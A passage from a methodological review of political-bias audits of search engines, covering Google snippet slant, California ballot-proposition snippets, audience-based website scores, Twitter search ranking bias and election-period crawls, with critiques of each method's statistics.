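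Hu and colleagues left out the other pairs because a text without any listed cues may still be partisan in ways the lexicon misses. This is reasonable, but it affects the result. Pages usually contain dozens of cues and snippets very few, so most of the excluded pairs probably had a snippet with no cues at all. If a page contains thirty cues and its snippet contains none, the snippet looks milder than the page by the audit's own standard, yet it is never counted as weakening the page's slant. If half of the pairs excluded under the longer list were like this, a third of all snippets would have weakened their page's slant, well above the 18–19% that amplified it. The audit therefore supports the claim that most snippets containing a partisan cue lean further than their pages, but not the broader claim that most snippets do.

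Snippets amplified the slant in 54–59% of cases for left-leaning queries and 55–58% for right-leaning ones, and the average Δ differed by at most 0.02. The gap was wider on some topics, such as immigration, where snippets amplified the slant in 61–67% of cases after left-leaning queries but only 27–46% after right-leaning ones. On the topic the researchers labelled "money", the figures were 30–40% after left-leaning queries and 52–53% after right-leaning ones. These two gaps point in opposite directions, and with about twenty topics to compare, a few large gaps could easily arise by chance.

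### Openings and hidden descriptions

Hu and colleagues found amplification more often than they had expected, and they examined whether the algorithm's tendency to select text from the openings of pages was the cause. News stories usually put the most important and specific facts first (the "inverted pyramid"), so the researchers suspected that the openings also contained the strongest partisan terms.

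The researchers also compared snippets with the hidden text in each page's code, and found that only 38–48% amplified the slant of that text. They suggested that Google may take many snippets from the hidden text, or that page authors may use more partisan language there than in the visible page. But if snippets matched the hidden text more closely, they should also have flipped its slant less often. They flipped it more often (26–31%, against 19–24% for the visible text), which makes it hard to account for both results with a single explanation.

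Some pages also include structured labels that tell search engines which parts of the page describe a person, an organisation or an event. A page's author could use these to give Google a fairer summary, or a more inflammatory one to attract clicks. But the labels made little difference. Amplification occurred in 59–61% of cases on pages that had them and 54–58% on pages that didn't.

Other researchers have examined whether news stories open with their most partisan language, and their results conflict. In *In Plain Sight*, Fan, White and colleagues (2019) had people mark biased passages in 300 articles on 100 events as reported by Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Loaded wording appeared disproportionately in the first quarter of an article, perhaps because writers wanted to hook readers early. Biased selection of facts was much more common and was spread evenly through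 the text.

In *Analyzing Political Bias and Unfairness in News Articles*, Chen, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2020) found that politically biased articles tended to start neutrally, and that the last quarter contributed most to a neural network's prediction of bias. They trained the network on articles from 41 news outlets, then removed each part of an article in turn and recorded how much the predicted probability of bias fell.

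The study by Fan and colleagues is the better test of the explanation, because people marked the wording itself. The network used by Chen and colleagues learned from labels for whole outlets, so it may have picked up other habits of those outlets' writers. But people found loaded wording hard to agree on, and two annotators had an overlap score of only 0.14 out of 1 on these passages before they discussed their choices. Neither study counted party vocabulary. Fan and colleagues give the example of a Fox News story in which Paul Ryan faces "a barrage of Biden grins, guffaws, snickers and interruptions", which is certainly loaded but contains no phrase that Republican politicians are known for. It is still plausible that pages open with their strongest party language, and this would be easy to test on the pages that Hu and colleagues already have.

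### Would a random passage do the same?

The amplification may have a simpler explanation that doesn't assume a preference for any part of the page. The average of the 30 to 52 cues on a typical page tends to be moderate because left-leaning and right-leaning cues cancel out. A typical snippet has only one or two cues, so there is little or nothing to cancel them out.

Suppose a page contains 30 cues, 18 with a score of 0.6 and 12 with a score of -0.6. Its text score is (18 × 0.6 - 12 × 0.6) / 30 = 0.12, a slight lean to the right. If a search engine picks a random passage that contains one cue, the cue has a 60% chance of scoring 0.6, which makes Δ 0.48 and the snippet amplified. It has a 40% chance of scoring -0.6, which makes Δ -0.72 and the snippet flipped. This selection doesn't favour partisan text, yet most of the snippets amplify the page's slant and none leave it unchanged. This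 hypothetical result is uncomfortably close to what Hu and colleagues found.

The same arithmetic can explain why snippets rarely weaken a page's slant. The researchers removed mildly partisan terms from the lexicon, so a snippet with only one listed term always gets a strong score. If the weakest term on the list scored 0.5, such a snippet could never weaken the slant of a page that scored between -0.5 and 0.5. It could only amplify the slant, flip it or leave it about the same.

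If the cues in two-cue snippets came independently from the invented page, half of these snippets would contain one cue from each side and score zero, which counts as weakened. The audit found far fewer weakened snippets than that. But Hu and colleagues observed that neighbouring cues usually come from the same argument and lean the same way, so a two-cue snippet will often score like a one-cue snippet.

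Going by the published figures, about 69–75% of the snippets that either amplified or flipped the slant amplified it. If each snippet contained one randomly chosen cue, this share would equal the share of the page's cues that match its overall slant. Pages on which seven out of ten cues favour one side would therefore produce roughly the observed ratio, and such pages are not unusual.

Another of the audit's results is open to the same objection. When Hu and colleagues compared snippets with the first 5% of the page's text, then with larger portions, the share of amplified snippets grew. They took this to mean that milder or opposing terms later in a page dilute or offset partisan terms at the top. But if cues are spread evenly, the first 5% of a typical page contains only about two of them, and it may well contain the snippet itself. A text that short will usually resemble the snippet, and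 the resemblance will fade as the text gets longer, even if the top of the page is no more partisan than the rest.

Google's algorithm may still contribute to the amplification. To find out, an auditor could draw random passages of the same length as the snippets from each page, keep those that contain at least one cue, and score them the same way. If 56% of the random passages also amplified the slant, the amplification would be due to shortness, and any method that quoted a line or two would produce it. If only 45% did, the remaining 11 percentage points would be due to how Google chooses text. Scoring passages from the top of the page and passages that match the query would then help show which preference was responsible. This would not need another crawl, because the pages and snippets have already been collected.

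The comparison would show why the snippet is one-sided, but not how it affects readers. Someone who reads only the snippet sees language from one side, although the invented page uses language from both. That reader misses the other side's language even if a random passage would have left it out too.

Hu and colleagues also ask what a good snippet should do. A partisan snippet can be useful if it warns readers that the page is partisan. But many people use Google as a neutral place to check facts, and the researchers suggest that a search engine could rewrite loaded passages in plainer language for them. They don't choose between these approaches, but argue that Google should choose one deliberately and explain its choice.

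### Sites with consistent differences

The audit also tested individual websites, using the ordinary left-to-right scores instead of Δ, which makes these tests less vulnerable to the problem of short passages. On the invented page, a random one-cue snippet scores 0.6 60% of the time and -0.6 the other 40%, so its average score is 0.12, the same as the page's. Each snippet's score differs widely from the page's, but the differences to the left and right cancel out on average. If a site's snippets score consistently further left or right than its pages, shortness alone is a poor explanation.

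Hu and colleagues tested every site with more than 100 scorable pairs: 235 sites with the longer list of cues and 113 with the shorter. After they corrected for the number of tests, 31 sites showed a significant difference with both lists. Twelve were news sites, including CNN, Reuters, Bloomberg and the Washington Examiner. Others included Twitter, YouTube and Ballotpedia, a nonprofit encyclopedia of American politics. The researchers could not tell whether a site's layout happened to interact with Google's algorithm or whether publishers were placing partisan phrases where Google would find them.

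This list also needs to be read with care because it relies on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. The test assumes that the differences would be symmetrical if there were no real effect. On the invented page they aren't, because misses to the right are 0.48 and misses to the left are 0.72. If every page on a site were like this one, misses to the left would account for about 64% of the total rank, and with enough pairs the test would show a difference even though the snippets were random. A site with a mixture of left-leaning and right-leaning pages would be much less affected. Testing whether the average difference is zero would avoid the problem.

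Menus and footers could also produce a consistent difference. The researchers acknowledge that their software kept this text when extracting pages, though they did not expect it to matter much. It may not matter much over the whole collection, but a site usually repeats the same menu on every page, so a cue in that menu would shift all of that site's page scores in the same direction and would rarely appear in a snippet.

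The list of 31 sites also includes some unexpected entries, such as Yellow Pages, Rate My Professors, two doctor directories and the obituary site Legacy.com. Legacy.com contributed 3,335 pairs, more than twice as many as CNN, probably because more than three quarters of the original queries were politicians' names, which many other people share. An obituary for someone who shares a politician's name can still contain ordinary words that one party's politicians use more often. So some of the audit's "partisan" snippets probably have nothing to do with politics, and the analysis would be worth repeating without the name queries.

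### California's ballot propositions

Two years later, a dispute over snippets in California gave researchers a case with a much clearer correct answer. In November 2020, Californians voted directly on 12 proposed laws, called ballot propositions. The California Secretary of State, who runs the state's elections, publishes a neutral guide that summarises each one and gives arguments from each side.

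Kemp (2020), in *Google’s Algorithmic Results are Putting Its Thumb on the Scale*, reported that Google was turning the guide's arguments into snippets. Tom Kemp, a former chief executive of a cybersecurity company, found one-sided snippets for seven of the 12 propositions. A search for "Prop 15" showed the argument in favour, while a search for "Proposition 15" in quotation marks showed the argument against. For Proposition 24, on data privacy, the snippet began "CON Proposition 24 reduces your privacy rights in California", according to an account on the campaign group Consumer Watchdog's website. A voter skimming it could easily have thought the state opposed the measure.

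*Google Says So(S)* (Lurie, 2021) reports an audit that began within an hour of Kemp's post. Lurie ran five queries for each proposition on four days, from 28 October to election day on 3 November, and collected 3,261 results. Lurie labelled each result by hand, rather than with a lexicon, as supporting the proposition, opposing it or neutral. Words such as "pro" or "vote yes" counted as support, "con" or "vote no" counted as opposition, and a result with both was neutral.

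Over the four days, 79% of results were neutral, 13% supported a proposition and 8% opposed one. The state's guide appeared 230 times, and in 24 cases the snippet implied that the Secretary of State had taken a position, 18 times in support and six in opposition. Of these 24 snippets, 21 appeared on the first day, when they made up 36% of the guide's 58 snippets.

Lurie tried to reuse the method of Hu and colleagues but couldn't, because there was too little text about each proposition to build a lexicon and much of the debate didn't divide along party lines. Supporters and opponents of a measure on kidney dialysis or data privacy don't necessarily talk like Republicans and Democrats.

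The guide, like the invented page above, is balanced overall but contains many passages that argue for one side. A passage chosen at random would often be one-sided too, so the audit can't show that Google's algorithm favours arguments over summaries. The hand labels can still help judge whether a snippet was misleading. The Secretary of State had no position on the propositions, so any snippet that suggested otherwise was misleading, however Google's software chose it.

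For this reason, Lurie prefers the word "distortion" to "bias". If half of the guide's snippets had supported the propositions and half had opposed them, they would have been balanced on average, but every one would still have misrepresented the state. Similarly, equal average amplification on the left and right in the earlier audit rules out a partisan advantage, but many of the snippets could still be misleading.

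The audit is small. It used one location and one person's labels, and its rules relied heavily on a few telltale words. It did not cover the period before Kemp's post, so it can't show how long the problem had lasted. Its percentages for support and opposition, 66% and 33%, don't match the counts of 18 and six, which give 75% and 25%.

Lurie also looked for signs that Google was promoting its own interests, because a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission had suggested that the snippets might harm Proposition 24, which would regulate companies like Google. The evidence was weak. Four of the six snippets that implied opposition from the state concerned this proposition, but two others implied support for it, and the results overall were no more negative about it than about other measures. Google had also not publicly opposed it.

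### Who fixed the snippets

The one-sided snippets nearly disappeared after the first day. Lurie suspected that Google had adjusted its algorithm in response to Kemp's post, but allowed for other explanations. Kemp's dated log supports one. On the evening of 29 October, the Secretary of State's office added a tag to its proposition pages that stops Google from using the marked text in snippets. The tag covered almost all of each page, so it removed any useful description along with the misleading snippets.

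On 2 November the tag went missing from the page for Proposition 24, and the snippet showing the argument against the measure came back. By that night the office had restored the tag and asked Google to process the page again, and the snippet disappeared. Lurie's only three one-sided snippets after the first day also date from 2 November. The paper doesn't say which propositions they concerned, but it records six one-sided snippets for Proposition 24 and only five queries a day for each proposition, so at least one of the three was probably about that measure. The state's changes explain the timing well, so there is no need to assume that Google changed anything.

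If a snippet changes after a complaint, an auditor who sees only the results page can't tell whether the search engine or the publisher changed it. Saving the linked page's code along with the results page would usually settle this, because any tag the publisher used to block the snippet would be visible in the code.

Google told Politico that its systems don't understand language as people do, and that a general block on arguments would be wrong because some pages are meant to advance a point of view. It added that website managers can block text themselves, and that it had trained staff from the Secretary of State's office to do so. *What Google Gets Wrong About this Biased Election Search Results Issue* (Kemp, 2020) replied that neither the state nor Ballotpedia had used this option until Kemp alerted them. Ballotpedia then fixed its pages for all 650 state and local measures it was following.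 Kemp argued that Google could easily compile a list of official election sites and treat them differently, which seems reasonable for a small number of sites that are legally required to be neutral. Such a list would not help with ordinary news pages, which have no agreed neutral passage to use instead.

### Snippet audits since 2019

No later audit appears to have repeated the comparison of ordinary political snippets with their pages, yet the original finding has entered the literature as an established fact. *Searching for Representation* (2021), an audit of searches for members of Congress, says that Google's featured snippets, the highlighted answers sometimes placed at the top of the page, make a results page more partisan. Hu and colleagues instead studied the ordinary snippets under links, and compared them with the linked pages, not with the whole results page.

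Zade, Wack and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Google's Search Headlines as a Potential Gateway to Misleading Content*, collected more than 800,000 headlines from Google around the 2020 presidential election and coded a sample of 5,600 by hand. The odds of promoting distrust in the election were almost three times as high for video headlines as for news headlines. But they coded only the headlines, without checking them against the content. They coded one video titled "LIVE 2020 Presidential Election Results" as informative, although it showed false results. Detecting such a mismatch requires a comparison like the one Hu and colleagues made between snippets and pages.

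Desheng Hu and Christo Wilson, two members of the original team, later worked with other researchers on search answers about health instead of politics. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care and judged the answers by hand. When an AI Overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same results page, they were inconsistent in 33% of cases. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested accuracy rather than partisan slant and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in AI Overviews.

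The closest recent counterpart to the 2019 audit is *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026). Xia, Batorski and colleagues compared 13,777 political news articles with summaries by the AI features of three browsers, Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. A language model, GPT-5.2, rated each article and each summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right.

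The summaries usually kept an article's slant or softened it. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary, while 95% of neutral articles received a neutral one. The 2019 audit found the opposite. The result for summaries fits Hu and colleagues' suggestion that rewriting a page might remove partisan language that quoting it would preserve.

The softening was sometimes uneven. Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. Across the three browsers, 41% of articles favourable to Republicans became more neutral, compared with 23% of articles hostile to them. Xia and colleagues think this may reflect how the original articles expressed those attitudes rather than a political preference in the summarisers. The difference is large enough to deserve a closer look, because a tool that softens praise for a party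 more often than criticism of it could change the balance of what people read.

Their method avoids the problem of averaging one cue against thirty, because the model rates each text as a whole. But length could still bias the ratings in the other direction, because a short summary gives the model fewer clues and it may then answer "neutral". Kennedy and colleagues found that commercial models already place too many news articles in the centre. Xia and colleagues checked the ratings against human labels and found 80% agreement on ideological slant, but the check covered only 25 articles and their 75 summaries. A stronger test would have the same model rate each summary and an equally long excerpt from the opening of its article.

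## Scoring websites by who shares them

Hu and colleagues could score at most a third of their snippet–page pairs, because in the rest the snippet or the page contained no partisan cue. Scoring the website behind each link mostly avoids this problem, because the score doesn't depend on the words in the snippet or page, but it requires a score for every website. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, derived their scores from the people who share links to each site on Twitter.

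### From voter records to a site's score

The researchers started with a large panel of Twitter accounts that they could link to US voter registration records, so they knew each user's party without having to ask. For each domain (the main part of a web address, such as cnn.com), they compared the proportion of the panel's Republicans who had shared links to it with the proportion of its Democrats. If pR and pD are these two proportions, the audience score is

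audience score = (pR - pD) / (pR + pD)

A website's score is calculated like the phrase score γ, but with people in place of words. It is -1 if only Democrats shared the site and 1 if only Republicans did.

The formula uses proportions because Twitter had more Democrats than Republicans. Suppose a panel has 300,000 Democrats and 200,000 Republicans, and 6,000 of the Democrats and 4,000 of the Republicans share a site. That is 2% of each party, so the site scores 0, even though more Democrats than Republicans share it.

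As with a phrase score, dividing 1 + s by 1 - s, where s is the audience score, shows how many times likelier a Republican was than a Democrat to share the site. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, used the same scores and listed those of some well-known outlets, from which the ratios follow:

| Website | Audience score | Who was likelier to share it |
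|---|---|---|
| Jacobin | -0.803 | Democrats, 9.2 times |
| Mother Jones | -0.697 | Democrats, 5.6 times |
| MSNBC | -0.624 | Democrats, 4.3 times |
| The New York Times | -0.260 | Democrats, 1.7 times |
| The Washington Post | -0.234 | Democrats, 1.6 times |
| Fox News | 0.608 | Republicans, 4.1 times |
| Breitbart | 0.742 | Republicans, 6.8 times |
| InfoWars | 0.782 | Republicans, 8.2 times |

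The order looks sensible, but the distances are harder to interpret. InfoWars, which is notorious for conspiracy theories, is only 0.04 to the right of Breitbart. The score measures how lopsided a site's audience is, so it can't distinguish a partisan site from an extreme or unreliable one when nearly all the people sharing each site belong to the same party.

The published list leaves out domains that people shared fewer than 50 times. It covers about 19,000 domains, but these include only 2,584 (22%) of the 11,902 news sites that the 2022 study identified. Scores for domains near the cut-off are also noisy, as are scores for rare phrases.

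The scores seem stable for popular sites. They correlate at 0.96 with an older set that Facebook researchers built from the links shared by users who described themselves as liberal or conservative. This agreement is impressive because the two sets come from different social networks and use different ways of establishing a person's politics. However, Facebook released scores for only its 500 most-shared domains, so the comparison provides little evidence about the thousands of smaller ones.

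### Giving more weight to the top results

The simplest way to score a whole results page is to average the scores of its links, but this treats the tenth link like the first. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues therefore adapted a rank-weighted average from earlier work on Twitter's search engine by Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*. It begins with the score of the first result, then takes the mean of the first two, the mean of the first three, and so on down the page. The final figure, which Kulshrestha and colleagues call the output bias, is the average of all these means. If s₁ is the score of the first result, s₂ that of the second, and r the number of results:

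B(i) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sᵢ) / i

Output bias = (B(1) + B(2) + … + B(r)) / r

The first result contributes to every mean and the last result to only one. On a page of five results, the first gets about 46% of the total weight, the second 26%, the third 16%, the fourth 9% and the fifth 4%.

Suppose a page has two links that score 0.6, two that score -0.6, and one that scores 0. Their plain average is 0 in any order, but the output bias changes when the engine rearranges them:

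| Rank | Right-leaning first | Mean so far | Left-leaning first | Mean so far | Alternating | Mean so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | -0.6 | -0.60 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | -0.6 | -0.60 | -0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | -0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | -0.6 | 0.15 | 0.6 | -0.15 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 5 | -0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | -0.6 | 0 |
| Output bias | | 0.35 | | -0.35 | | 0.15 |

Reordering the same five links changes the page's score by as much as 0.7, which is most of the gap between the scores of The New York Times and Fox News. Even the page that alternates between the two sides leans right, because some site has to come first. So a lean of 0.15 on a single page isn't evidence of partisan bias, and an auditor has to average over many pages to see whether one side comes first more often.

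Kulshrestha and colleagues chose the weights by convention, modelling them on average precision, a standard measure of how well a search engine ranks relevant documents, rather than fitting them to clicks. The weights are still reasonable. The top three results get 63% of the weight on a page of ten and 50% on a page of fifteen, which is fairly close to the share of clicks they receive in practice.

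Kulshrestha and colleagues drop results without a score and renumber the rest. If the only scored link on a page is to Breitbart in ninth place, the whole page therefore scores 0.742, as if Breitbart had come first. This hardly matters on Twitter, where most authors can be scored, but it could matter a lot for an audit of Google that scores only news sites, because just one in seven of the results that people saw in the 2022 study led to a news site.

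### Google after the 2017 inauguration

Robertson, Jiang and colleagues applied the scores to results pages that they had collected through a browser extension from 187 people after the inauguration. A companion paper by Robertson and colleagues describes the searches. The extension began with 21 queries, such as "Donald Trump", "Republican", "liberal" and "Russia". It then searched for Google's four autocomplete suggestions for each, making 105 queries per person. In all, it collected normal and incognito pages for 15,337 searches.

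The results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so weighting them by rank moved the average page to the right of its unweighted mean. This runs against the common complaint that Google pushes conservative sites down the page. But the finding concerns only the order of links on the first page, and conservative sites that never reached that page would not have affected it.

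The audit doesn't show why the top of the page leaned further right. The lean varied with the query and the type of component, and Google puts some components in regular places, with fact panels and news boxes prominent at the top. If the sites in those components had more Republican audiences than the ordinary links below them, the page layout could produce the whole pattern.

The queries could also explain the rightward lean. The only American politicians among the 21 starting queries were Trump and Mike Pence, the new vice-president. A search engine should probably put politicians' official sites near the top when people search for their names. If Google did so, the top of those pages would lean right because of who had just won the election. Repeating the searches with an equal number of Democratic names, or running an audit after a Democrat's inauguration, would test this.

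The researchers found little evidence of a "filter bubble", in which a search engine shows people results that match their existing views. This is compatible with the companion paper's finding that the amount of personalisation varied with people's political preferences, because that paper measured how much the links differed between the normal and incognito windows, regardless of the links' political leaning. If Google replaces a link to The Washington Post with one to The New York Times, the list of links changes but the average audience score barely does.

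The sample was not ideal for detecting a filter bubble on the right. Half of the participants called themselves liberal, and only 22% viewed Trump positively, while his approval rating among Americans averaged 42% at the time. That leaves about 40 Trump supporters, spread over five weeks of changing news.

### Twitter search, where the input is visible

An outsider who audits Google can see the ranked page but not the pool of pages that Google ranked. Twitter was more open, and Kulshrestha and colleagues used this to measure how far the lean of its search results came from the ranking and how far from the tweets themselves. They defined the input bias as the plain average score of every tweet that matched the query, which is the lean a user would see on average if the engine picked tweets at random. Ranking bias is then a subtraction:

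Ranking bias = output bias - input bias

Suppose the five links in the table came from a pool with an average score of -0.2. With the right-leaning links first, the output bias is 0.35 and the ranking bias is 0.55. Picking five links that average 0 from that pool accounts for 0.20 of the ranking bias, and their order accounts for the other 0.35. The Google audit compared a page's weighted and unweighted averages, so it could measure only the effect of order.

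Kulshrestha and colleagues collected tweets for a week in December 2015, when one Republican and one Democratic presidential debate took place. Their 25 queries were the names of 17 candidates and eight ways of referring to the debates. Every ten minutes, without logging in, they saved the first page of results for each query, which listed the top 20. To measure the input to the search, they also collected all the week's tweets that contained the queries, more than 8.2 million from 1.88 million users.

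They scored each tweet by its author's politics because 140 characters are often too few to judge. To estimate an author's politics, they compared the topics of the accounts the author followed with the topics of those followed by known Democrats and known Republicans. The method could score nearly everyone it was tried on. It got the party right for 92% of US senators and 86% of ordinary users who had stated their politics in their profiles.

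Kulshrestha and colleagues use positive numbers for Democrats, the reverse of the audience score, so the directions are given here as D and R:

| Query | Input bias | Output bias | Ranking bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | D 0.03 | D 0.21 | 0.18 towards D |
| Bernie Sanders | D 0.55 | D 0.71 | 0.16 towards D |
| Donald Trump | D 0.19 | D 0.29 | 0.10 towards D |
| Ted Cruz | R 0.11 | R 0.48 | 0.37 towards R |
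| Jeb Bush | D 0.09 | R 0.31 | 0.40 towards R |
| republican debate | D 0.27 | D 0.53 | 0.26 towards D |
| rep debate | D 0.40 | D 0.31 | 0.09 towards R |

The search results for Bernie Sanders leaned heavily towards Democrats, but most of that lean was already in the tweets that mentioned him. An auditor who saw only the results would have attributed all of it to Twitter's algorithm. The ranking mattered more for Jeb Bush. Democrats wrote slightly more of the tweets that mentioned him, yet the top results leaned clearly Republican.

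On average, the ranking moved the results for each party's candidates towards that party, by 0.14 for Democrats and 0.18 for Republicans. Trump was an exception, so the ranking shifted the results for both parties' front-runners towards Democratic authors. The wording of a query could also matter. The ranking moved the results for "republican debate" and "rep debate" in opposite directions, although both refer to the same event.

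Much of this ranking bias seems to come from popularity. When Kulshrestha and colleagues ranked the tweets only by number of retweets, Bush's results moved 0.46 towards Republicans, compared with 0.40 under Twitter's own ranking. The two rankings also produced similar shifts for most of the other candidates. Democrats tweeted about Bush more, but the tweets about him that spread came from Republicans. A search engine that ranks popular tweets higher can therefore produce a partisan shift without using any information about politics. The two rankings matched poorly for a few queries, so popularity doesn't explain all of the bias.

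The authors' lean also doesn't show which candidate benefits. Kulshrestha and colleagues printed a few randomly chosen tweets by Democratic authors from the top results for Trump, and by Republican authors from those for Clinton, and described all of them as criticism or ridicule. If Democratic authors dominate the results for both Sanders and Trump, both pages "lean left", but the results are probably good for Sanders and bad for Trump. Similarly, if a search for a Republican senator returns mostly left-leaning websites, the senator may be getting bad coverage, but someone has to read the articles to find out.

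In 2019 the team extended this work to web search, where an outsider can calculate the output bias but not the input bias.

### What a site's audience leaves out

A site's audience can lean towards one party for reasons unrelated to its writing. In the Twitter study, sport had more weight in the profiles of known Republicans, while technology and entertainment had more weight in those of known Democrats. A site that reports only football scores could therefore have a Republican audience score.

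Local news is a more serious problem for search audits. A newspaper in a rural county where most people vote Republican would get a strongly Republican score even for its reports on school closures and roadworks, simply because of where its readers live. If Google showed local results to people in that county, an auditor would find that Republicans were getting right-leaning results, even though Google had chosen those results by location.

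For similar reasons, a score of 0 means only that the same proportion of each party shared a site, not that the site is neutral. Mainstream national outlets tend to score slightly below zero, and Robertson and colleagues warn in the 2022 study that scores below zero are not evidence of a left-leaning bias. Audience scores are therefore much more useful for comparing pages than for judging whether a page is biased. If one page averages -0.25 and another -0.05, the sites on the first have a more Democratic audience on average. Neither figure can show whether Google is fair, because nobody has established what a fair page would score.

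Sharing is also an imperfect sign of approval, since people post links to criticize them. If Democrats often shared Breitbart articles in outrage, its score would be closer to zero than its actual following would justify. This error usually pulls partisan sites' scores towards the middle, so it should make an audit understate differences between sites more often than it creates false ones.

A domain's score also applies to every page on it. An investigation of a Democratic governor, an opinion column by a conservative and a recipe all get -0.260 if they are on the New York Times site. The problem can be worse for official sites. Members of the House of Representatives have their web pages under house.gov, so searches for a Republican member and a Democratic one can both return official pages with the same score, even though each page consists largely of one party's message. An audit that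 uses politicians' names as queries will encounter this problem repeatedly.

Social networks have the same problem in an extreme form. Google's results pages sometimes include a box of recent tweets from one account. A box of Trump's tweets and a box of Clinton's both get the score for twitter.com, which describes neither. YouTube hosts videos from across the political spectrum, and Wikipedia's articles on abortion and volcanoes share one domain. In the 2022 study, Robertson and colleagues removed Twitter, YouTube and Wikipedia from their list of news sites. This keeps meaningless scores out of the averages, but it also excludes some of the places where people learn about politics.

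The scores also go out of date. Robertson and colleagues used the 2018 scores for searches that people made in 2020, which is probably safe for The New York Times but less so for a site that had since changed its owner or its politics. The formula adjusts for how many Republicans and Democrats are in the panel but can't adjust for which ones are on Twitter, so if moderates leave the platform, a site's score can drift even though the site hasn't changed. An auditor who wants to compare results pages over several years has to choose between old scores that may be wrong and new scores that may reflect a different set of users.

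### Do site scores agree with the text?

Hu and colleagues' page scores do not correlate strongly with existing website ratings, but this does not prove that either measure is wrong. A page about gun violence will contain Democratic cues even if a conservative site published it. A fairer test would average the text scores of several hundred pages from each site, which would cancel much of this variation, and compare those averages with the audience scores.

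The Twitter study offers better evidence about how well a source's politics predict the leaning of a single item, because people judged each tweet. Kulshrestha and colleagues showed 881 tweets from the search results, without the authors' names, to paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Ten raters labelled each tweet as favouring Democrats, favouring Republicans or neutral. Of the tweets that raters found strongly Republican, 75% came from authors the method had classed as Republican. Of those they found strongly Democratic, 80% came from authors classed as Democratic.

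But strongly partisan tweets made up only 28% of the sample. Among tweets that leaned only slightly Republican, just 22% had Republican authors and 56% had Democratic ones. Over the whole sample, the author's category matched the direction of the tweet about 59% of the time. So the source is a fairly good guide to the most partisan items but a poor guide to less partisan ones, which are probably more common on an ordinary page of news results.

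Websites may do better than Twitter users on this test because an outlet has editors and a house style. They may also do worse, because an outlet publishes hundreds of writers as well as news agency reports. No one seems to have repeated the test with news articles from search results, although it would need only a few hundred articles with the outlet's name removed.

Agreement between different website ratings is easier to find. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022), an audit that used synthetic users, scored its results with several indices, including the 2018 audience scores, the Facebook scores and an index based on how news sites depict the parties. The figures varied with the index, partly because each one covers a different set of sites, but the overall pattern was the same. This is reassuring about the choice between site ratings, though any of them can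 still misjudge a page that is unlike the rest of its site.

Rating each page separately would solve that problem, but one page can contain liberal, moderate and conservative material at once. Epstein (2026), a psychologist who has long accused Google of influencing elections, describes an attempt to place web pages automatically on a scale from liberal to conservative. The ratings never got past 80% agreement with human raters, mainly because of this mixed content. In 2025 Epstein's team replaced the single scale with independent ratings for the three kinds of content, and Epstein reports that agreement then improved. An audience score can't be divided this way, because a person who shares a link shares the whole page.

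## Repeated crawls around elections

Many of the largest audits of search results cover the weeks or months before an election, because an election provides a list of candidates, a fixed date and a reason for people to search. A crawler enters the same queries every day or month and saves each results page for scoring. Repetition helps because a single page can lean either way by chance and the news changes quickly during a campaign.

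### Candidates and members of Congress

Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Search Media and Elections*, searched Google for the name of every candidate for federal office, every day for six months before the 2018 midterms. They collected more than 4 million web addresses. Stanford News reported in *Search results not biased along party lines, Stanford scholars find* (2019) that there were over 3,000 candidates, of whom 878 reached the general election ballot.

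The team scored news sites with a method from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had labelled about 44,000 Twitter users as liberal or conservative by whether they retweeted Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump in 2016. A site's score depends on which group shared it, so it is an audience score based on retweets instead of voter registration.

Most of the news sources were close to the centre, with slightly more on the centre-left, but there were also clusters of highly partisan sites on the left and especially the right. The pattern was much the same for Democratic and Republican candidates. Incumbents and challengers differed far more, with "strikingly" less partisan results for incumbents. The researchers had expected this because political scientists have found that incumbents hold more moderate positions. Another reason may be that mainstream outlets cover people in office and leave many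 challengers to smaller, more partisan sites.

Jeff Hancock, one of the researchers, told Stanford News that Google's algorithm "is not biased along political lines" and favours authoritative sources. The comparison between parties supports only the narrower claim that Democrats and Republicans had similar results, which would still have been true if Google had shown too many left-leaning sites for every candidate. The team also left out social media, campaign websites and encyclopedias, because a partisan score for those sites would mean little.

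In *Searching for Elected Officials*, Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched Google daily from 1 September to 31 December 2020 for members of the House of Representatives from all 435 districts and Washington, DC. They collected 20.1 million results pages containing 302 million results. Seven domains, including Twitter and Wikipedia, supplied 64.2% of those results. Google prioritized politicians' own social media, government and personal pages over news, local news over national, and reliable news over unreliable.

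The partisanship of the results did not differ significantly between Democratic and Republican members. But scoring whole websites is unlikely to reveal a difference when both parties' members appear on the same few domains.

The size of this crawl is also a little misleading, because most of its 20.1 million pages are near-copies. The total is close to what a crawler would collect by searching for nearly every member from nearly every district every day, and Wan and colleagues found that searches for the same member on the same day gave similar results wherever they came from. The 435 members and 122 days make about 53,000 combinations of member and day, and the results for many of those probably resemble the previous day's. The crawl still has plenty of data on searches for members' names, but it has little on searches for anything else.

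The choice of search terms may matter less when people look up candidates. *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections* (Trielli and Diakopoulos, 2022) found that liberals and conservatives can use different ones for the same candidates, but the difference was too small to produce divergent results on Google.

### Google and Bing before the 2024 election

During the 2024 campaign, Trump claimed that Google's results and search suggestions favoured Kamala Harris, according to Bruns's (2026) conference notes, *Patterns in Search Results for Queries about the 2024 US Election*. The notes summarise a talk about an audit from those months. Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025), in *Search engines in polarized media environment*, collected results from both Google and Bing once a month between June and October. They then searched every day from 23 October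 until 10 November, apart from three days when their system failed.

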